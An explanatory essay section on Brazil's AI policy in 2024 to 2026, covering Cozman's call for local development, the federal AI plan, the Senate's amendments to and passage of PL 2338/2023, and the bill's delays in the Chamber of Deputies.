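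Retraining is a more direct answer to automation, but the account by the Academia Brasileira de Ciências gives reasons to doubt that it would be enough. The Academy expected the benefits of AI to go mostly to highly educated people and saw a real risk that only very skilled programmers would keep their jobs. Programmers who lost their jobs would need other work to retrain for, and the Academy thought AI also threatened jobs in education, law, health and administration. Almeida had suggested in Pesquisa FAPESP that Brazil, with its large social inequalities, should encourage automation that improves the work of less qualified people instead of replacing them, which would reduce the number of people who need retraining.

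## 2024 to 2026: the Senate's vote and the call for a development policy

In July 2024 Cozman told the French magazine ActuIA that Brazil talked a lot about how to regulate AI and very little about how to develop it locally. Calvi published the interview on 11 July, two days after a Senate committee had postponed considering PL 2338/2023.

Cozman said that Brazil had made relatively few of the large investments that support a whole field, had no AI strategy with clear resources, and had too few trained people. He acknowledged that the government had taken an interest and written policies. He also thought Brazil had a good deal to build on, including an old research community and public institutions that produce good data, such as the space research institute INPE and the statistics institute IBGE. Companies that invested in research could already pay less tax, which helped to fund several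 private laboratories.

Training was the topic Cozman raised most often. AI specialists were leaving Brazil faster than before, while companies in the country competed for those who stayed. He thought that if Brazil trained more people, more entrepreneurs would succeed, and their companies would give other specialists a reason to stay.

The other interviewee, Giordano Cabral, had seen training alone fail to do this. Cabral chairs the board of CESAR, an innovation centre in Recife. In the 1990s the city's federal university taught computing to an international standard, but graduates had no local market to work in. CESAR's founders set it up to bring in demanding projects and clients, and the technology district that grew from this now has more than 400 companies. If Recife is typical, Brazil will train people for other countries unless it also has employers for them.

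In the interview, Cozman complained about what Brazil was neglecting. He did not name PL 2338/2023 or ask for weaker rules, and Congress could pass a strict AI law and fund research too. But regulation and development overlap in practice, because he expected finance and human resources to remain important users of AI in Brazil, and the 2023 bill classed credit scoring and recruitment software as high-risk.

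### The federal AI plan

Later that month the federal government presented the Brazilian Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA), with planned spending of about R$23 billion over four years. The yearly average is between five and six times the R$1 billion a year that the Brazilian Academy of Sciences had suggested in the report Cozman helped to draft. The planned spending largely addressed his complaint about a strategy without clear resources, but it doesn't show how much the government went on to spend or how many specialists it trained.

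Part of the plan concerns the government's own use of AI. A speaker at a hearing summarised by the Câmara dos Deputados said that 42 public bodies had 117 AI systems in operation. Brazil led Latin America in readiness to use AI in government but ranked 36th in the world. These figures are a poor measure of local development, because a ministry can buy its system from a Brazilian start-up or from a multinational.

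The plan prompted some of the discussion that Cozman had found lacking. In July 2025 the Senate's science committee chose AI policy, including the PBIA, as the public policy it would evaluate that year. The evaluation would cover how far government policies had advanced AI development and improved people's lives.

### The deal in the Senate

By late 2024 the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta were resisting PL 2338/2023, as Brasil de Fato reported before the committee vote. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur responsible for revising the text, belonged to the opposition Liberal Party and needed an agreement that both the government and his own side could accept.

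The main dispute was over "information integrity", the bill's term for a supply of reliable, diverse and accurate information. Marcos Rogério, the opposition leader, feared that rules on it would restrict free expression. Senado Federal's *Ata da 24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial* (2024), the record of the committee's meeting on 5 December, lists what Gomes removed:

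- the classification of AI systems in internet applications as high-risk, which he considered too generic
- risks to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism as grounds for adding new uses to the high-risk list
- Article 31, which would have made developers of generative AI take steps against foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment and information integrity before selling their products

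Suppose a social network's recommendation system keeps promoting false stories about a candidate. The system might have been high-risk from the start under the earlier draft, but under the amended one a regulator would need a reason other than harm to the election to add it to the high-risk list.

Information integrity remained in the bill as a general principle. Randolfe Rodrigues, the government's leader in Congress, therefore thought the deal had done it no harm, according to an Agência Brasil article that Brasil de Fato republished.

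The committee approved the text that day, and the full Senate approved it on 10 December. Congresso em Foco described the second vote as symbolic, meaning senators did not register individual votes, but the official record lists Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta as opponents. The Senate also shelved PL 21/2020, the bill that Cozman and his co-authors wrote about in 2022.

Gomes thanked supporters including the banking federation Febraban, the São Paulo industry federation Fiesp and Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital rights groups. He said the CNI had also indicated that it agreed with the text.

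### What the Senate passed

The Senate's text keeps the two main risk categories. Brasil de Fato's report on the vote gives autonomous weapons, subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions, live face recognition in public places as examples of banned uses. High-risk uses, which require an algorithmic impact assessment, include self-driving vehicles, health care, water and electricity supply, and selection for public jobs and university places.

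It is less certain that loan decisions are still high-risk, because credit scoring is not among the examples Brasil de Fato gives. The list is open, so regulators could treat lending as high-risk later, though they would have to justify the decision. Article 6 gives rights specifically to people affected by high-risk systems. If the bank's system in the earlier example fell outside that category, the customer might have to rely on the right of review in the data protection law.

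Scientific research has clearer protection. Gomes rejected an amendment to widen the law's exemptions because, he said, Article 1 already broadly exempted scientific research and development. Researchers would still have to obey other relevant laws. He did not say whether companies that test commercial products before selling them are also exempt. The bill keeps regulatory sandboxes, which such companies could use.

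The ANPD coordinates a new national system of AI regulation and governance, the SIA, and existing agencies regulate AI in their own sectors.

Musicians such as Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque supported the copyright rules. Researchers, journalists and teachers could use protected works for non-commercial purposes if they obtained them legitimately and did not harm the authors' rights. *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) notes that commercial developers would have to pay. A university could probably train a Portuguese language model on newspaper articles for research without paying the publishers, but a start-up that sold a similar model would owe them money. Cozman gave language software as one example of AI that Brazil needs to adapt for itself.

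### Cozman's earlier concerns and the amended bill

Cozman has made no known public comment on the Senate's vote, or on the bill in 2025 or 2026. The ActuIA interview is his latest known statement on regulation. The comparison below is therefore not his, and it can't show whether he approved of the result.

| Concern | When Cozman raised it | What the Senate's text does |
|---|---|---|
| One law can't suit every sector | 2022, with Oliveira and Veiga | Keeps a general law but gives sector agencies the main role |
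| Congress can't amend laws fast enough | 2022, with Oliveira and Veiga | Lets regulators add high-risk uses and requires periodic studies of whether the law needs updating |
| Very restrictive rules would lead Brazil to import AI | 2023 | Drops or softens several duties but keeps the bans and the high-risk category |
| Congress might regulate too early | 2023, with Oliveira and Veiga | Postpones rules on interactive AI but adds duties for some generative systems |
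| Brazil gives little attention to developing AI | 2024 | Encourages training for workers and keeps sandboxes |

Suppliers would no longer have to assess the risk of every system before selling it, because the Senate made this a recommended good practice. This is probably the most useful change for small companies. The Senate also removed some of the requirements for algorithmic impact assessments, which Gomes called excessive. A start-up with a high-risk product would still face much of the expense that could favour larger foreign competitors.

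One of the new duties could help Brazilian companies. Developers of general-purpose and generative AI that poses a systemic risk would have to provide technical documentation and instructions that other businesses can understand. A small company that adapts a language model developed abroad for doctors needs this information to meet its own obligations. But the duty covers only models with systemic risk, so a company that builds on a smaller model might not get the information.

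The Senate also had to choose between helping Brazilian equipment manufacturers and helping Brazilian AI developers. An amendment proposed special zones for AI data centres, where companies could import equipment tax-free. This might have lowered computing costs for the developers, but Gomes rejected it because it could discourage the manufacturers. In his call for local development, Cozman does not say which group the government should favour.

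The bill encourages continuing education for workers in general. That could help people whose jobs change because of AI, but it would do little about the shortage of AI specialists.

### Does the bill kill innovation?

In July 2025 Bruno Bioni, Laura Schertel Mendes and Virgílio Almeida replied to critics who said that regulation kills innovation and that Brazil was copying Europe. Bioni and colleagues considered the Brazilian bill less prescriptive than the European law, with less centralised supervision. They described the European law as more than 200 pages of rules that could soon be out of date. The Senate had also gone through four substitute drafts after holding public hearings.

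They have a good case on supervision, but the Brazilian bill still sorts uses of AI by risk much as the European law does. They are only partly right to present the Brazilian approach as regulation after the fact, since a ban applies before anyone has suffered harm.

Their main evidence that rules and innovation can go together is Pix, Brazil's popular instant payment system, which grew out of collaboration between the Central Bank and financial institutions under heavy regulation. But the Central Bank developed and runs Pix, which makes it a good example of a public body building something useful, close to what Cozman wanted from a development policy. It is weaker evidence that duties on private developers lead to better products.

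The three authors share Cozman's worry about imported technology but expect the problem to come from too little regulation. Their example is a law in the state of Goiás that emphasises the rights of AI developers and operators and tries to attract data centres, without clearly reserving any of the computing capacity for Brazilian companies or universities. They warn that a national version would leave Brazil supplying data and natural resources while importing systems unsuited to its needs, and they point to faulty face recognition in Goiás.

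Cozman's worry and theirs are compatible. Costly duties could hurt small developers, while a law with few duties could attract foreign data centres that do little for local research. Which effect matters more will probably depend on the government's other policies, such as whether it gives universities access to computing power.

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida then asked the Chamber for development measures, including shared data for training AI systems, support for research on open systems, and money for digital literacy and for licensing copyrighted works. They also wanted a compulsory periodic review of the federal AI plan and a stronger role for Cade, the competition authority, against monopolies. A year after Cozman's interview, some of the bill's leading defenders thus accepted that regulation alone was not enough.

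### Did the Senate weaken the protections?

Other critics thought the Senate had conceded too much. André Fernandes, who directs a law and technology research institute in Recife and belongs to Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Agência Brasil that the changes on information integrity weakened the text. He blamed pressure from the rapporteur's political base. But he said the deletions might have little effect, since information integrity was still one of the bill's founding principles.

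His second point may be too generous, because a principle is harder to enforce than a specific duty, as with PL 21/2020. Without Article 31, a regulator who thinks a company has neglected information integrity has a weaker legal basis for acting.

Senator Humberto Costa supported the bill but regretted two omissions. He argued that someone who asks an AI system for an article should get trustworthy information. Developers would struggle to promise this because language models often make mistakes and come with no guarantee of accuracy, as Cozman had pointed out in his interview. But Article 31 required only measures against reasonably foreseeable risks, so this difficulty was not a strong reason to delete it.

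Costa also wanted workers to have a right to human review. He described app workers who lose their access without knowing why, and he expected the same to happen with automated hiring and dismissal. Gomes rejected several amendments on labour because he thought that the text already had minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the details. This leaves app workers waiting for a policy that the government might not write.

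Paula Guedes, another member of Coalizão Direitos na Rede, considered the Senate's text the minimum for using AI safely in Brazil. She wanted it to pass soon because companies were already using AI and artists were losing work to it. She hoped the Chamber would add to the text.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. A special committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), whose report found support for a Brazilian model distinct from both American self-regulation and European centralisation. Bioni, the organisation's founder, had described the bill in the same way in July. Some people at the hearings were dissatisfied with the bill. In June, *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025), by the technology industry association Brasscom, asked deputies to consider different regulatory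 models.

A year later the Chamber still had no final text. On 9 June 2026 its president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, had not finished his report. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, reports that Motta also cited other business blocking the agenda and the need to talk to the Senate first. Consulting the senators makes sense because any changes to the bill would go back to them, as Gomes had expected when he called their vote a first step.

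That month, the Chamber's science and technology committee approved a narrower bill setting rules on AI for consumers, including transparency, human review of automated decisions, deletion of data and audits for discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Several of these rules overlap with PL 2338/2023, so deputies would need to make the two bills consistent if both passed.

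In July Congress postponed the main vote until after the elections. Startupi pointed out that companies meanwhile had to adapt to immediate and strict requirements from the Superior Electoral Court. The court had made rules for its own field while Congress was still debating a general law, which fits the 2022 argument that legislation is slow and specialised rules have advantages. But the court's rules don't help people affected by AI in other fields, such as bank customers and job applicants.

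PL 2338/2023 was still in the Chamber on 5 November 2026, when Caldero wrote about its copyright provisions.

The high-risk duties in Europe's AI Act were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment. A delay would reduce foreign companies' head start in complying with similar duties in Brazil. It would also give deputies less European experience to learn from if they voted before the duties took effect.
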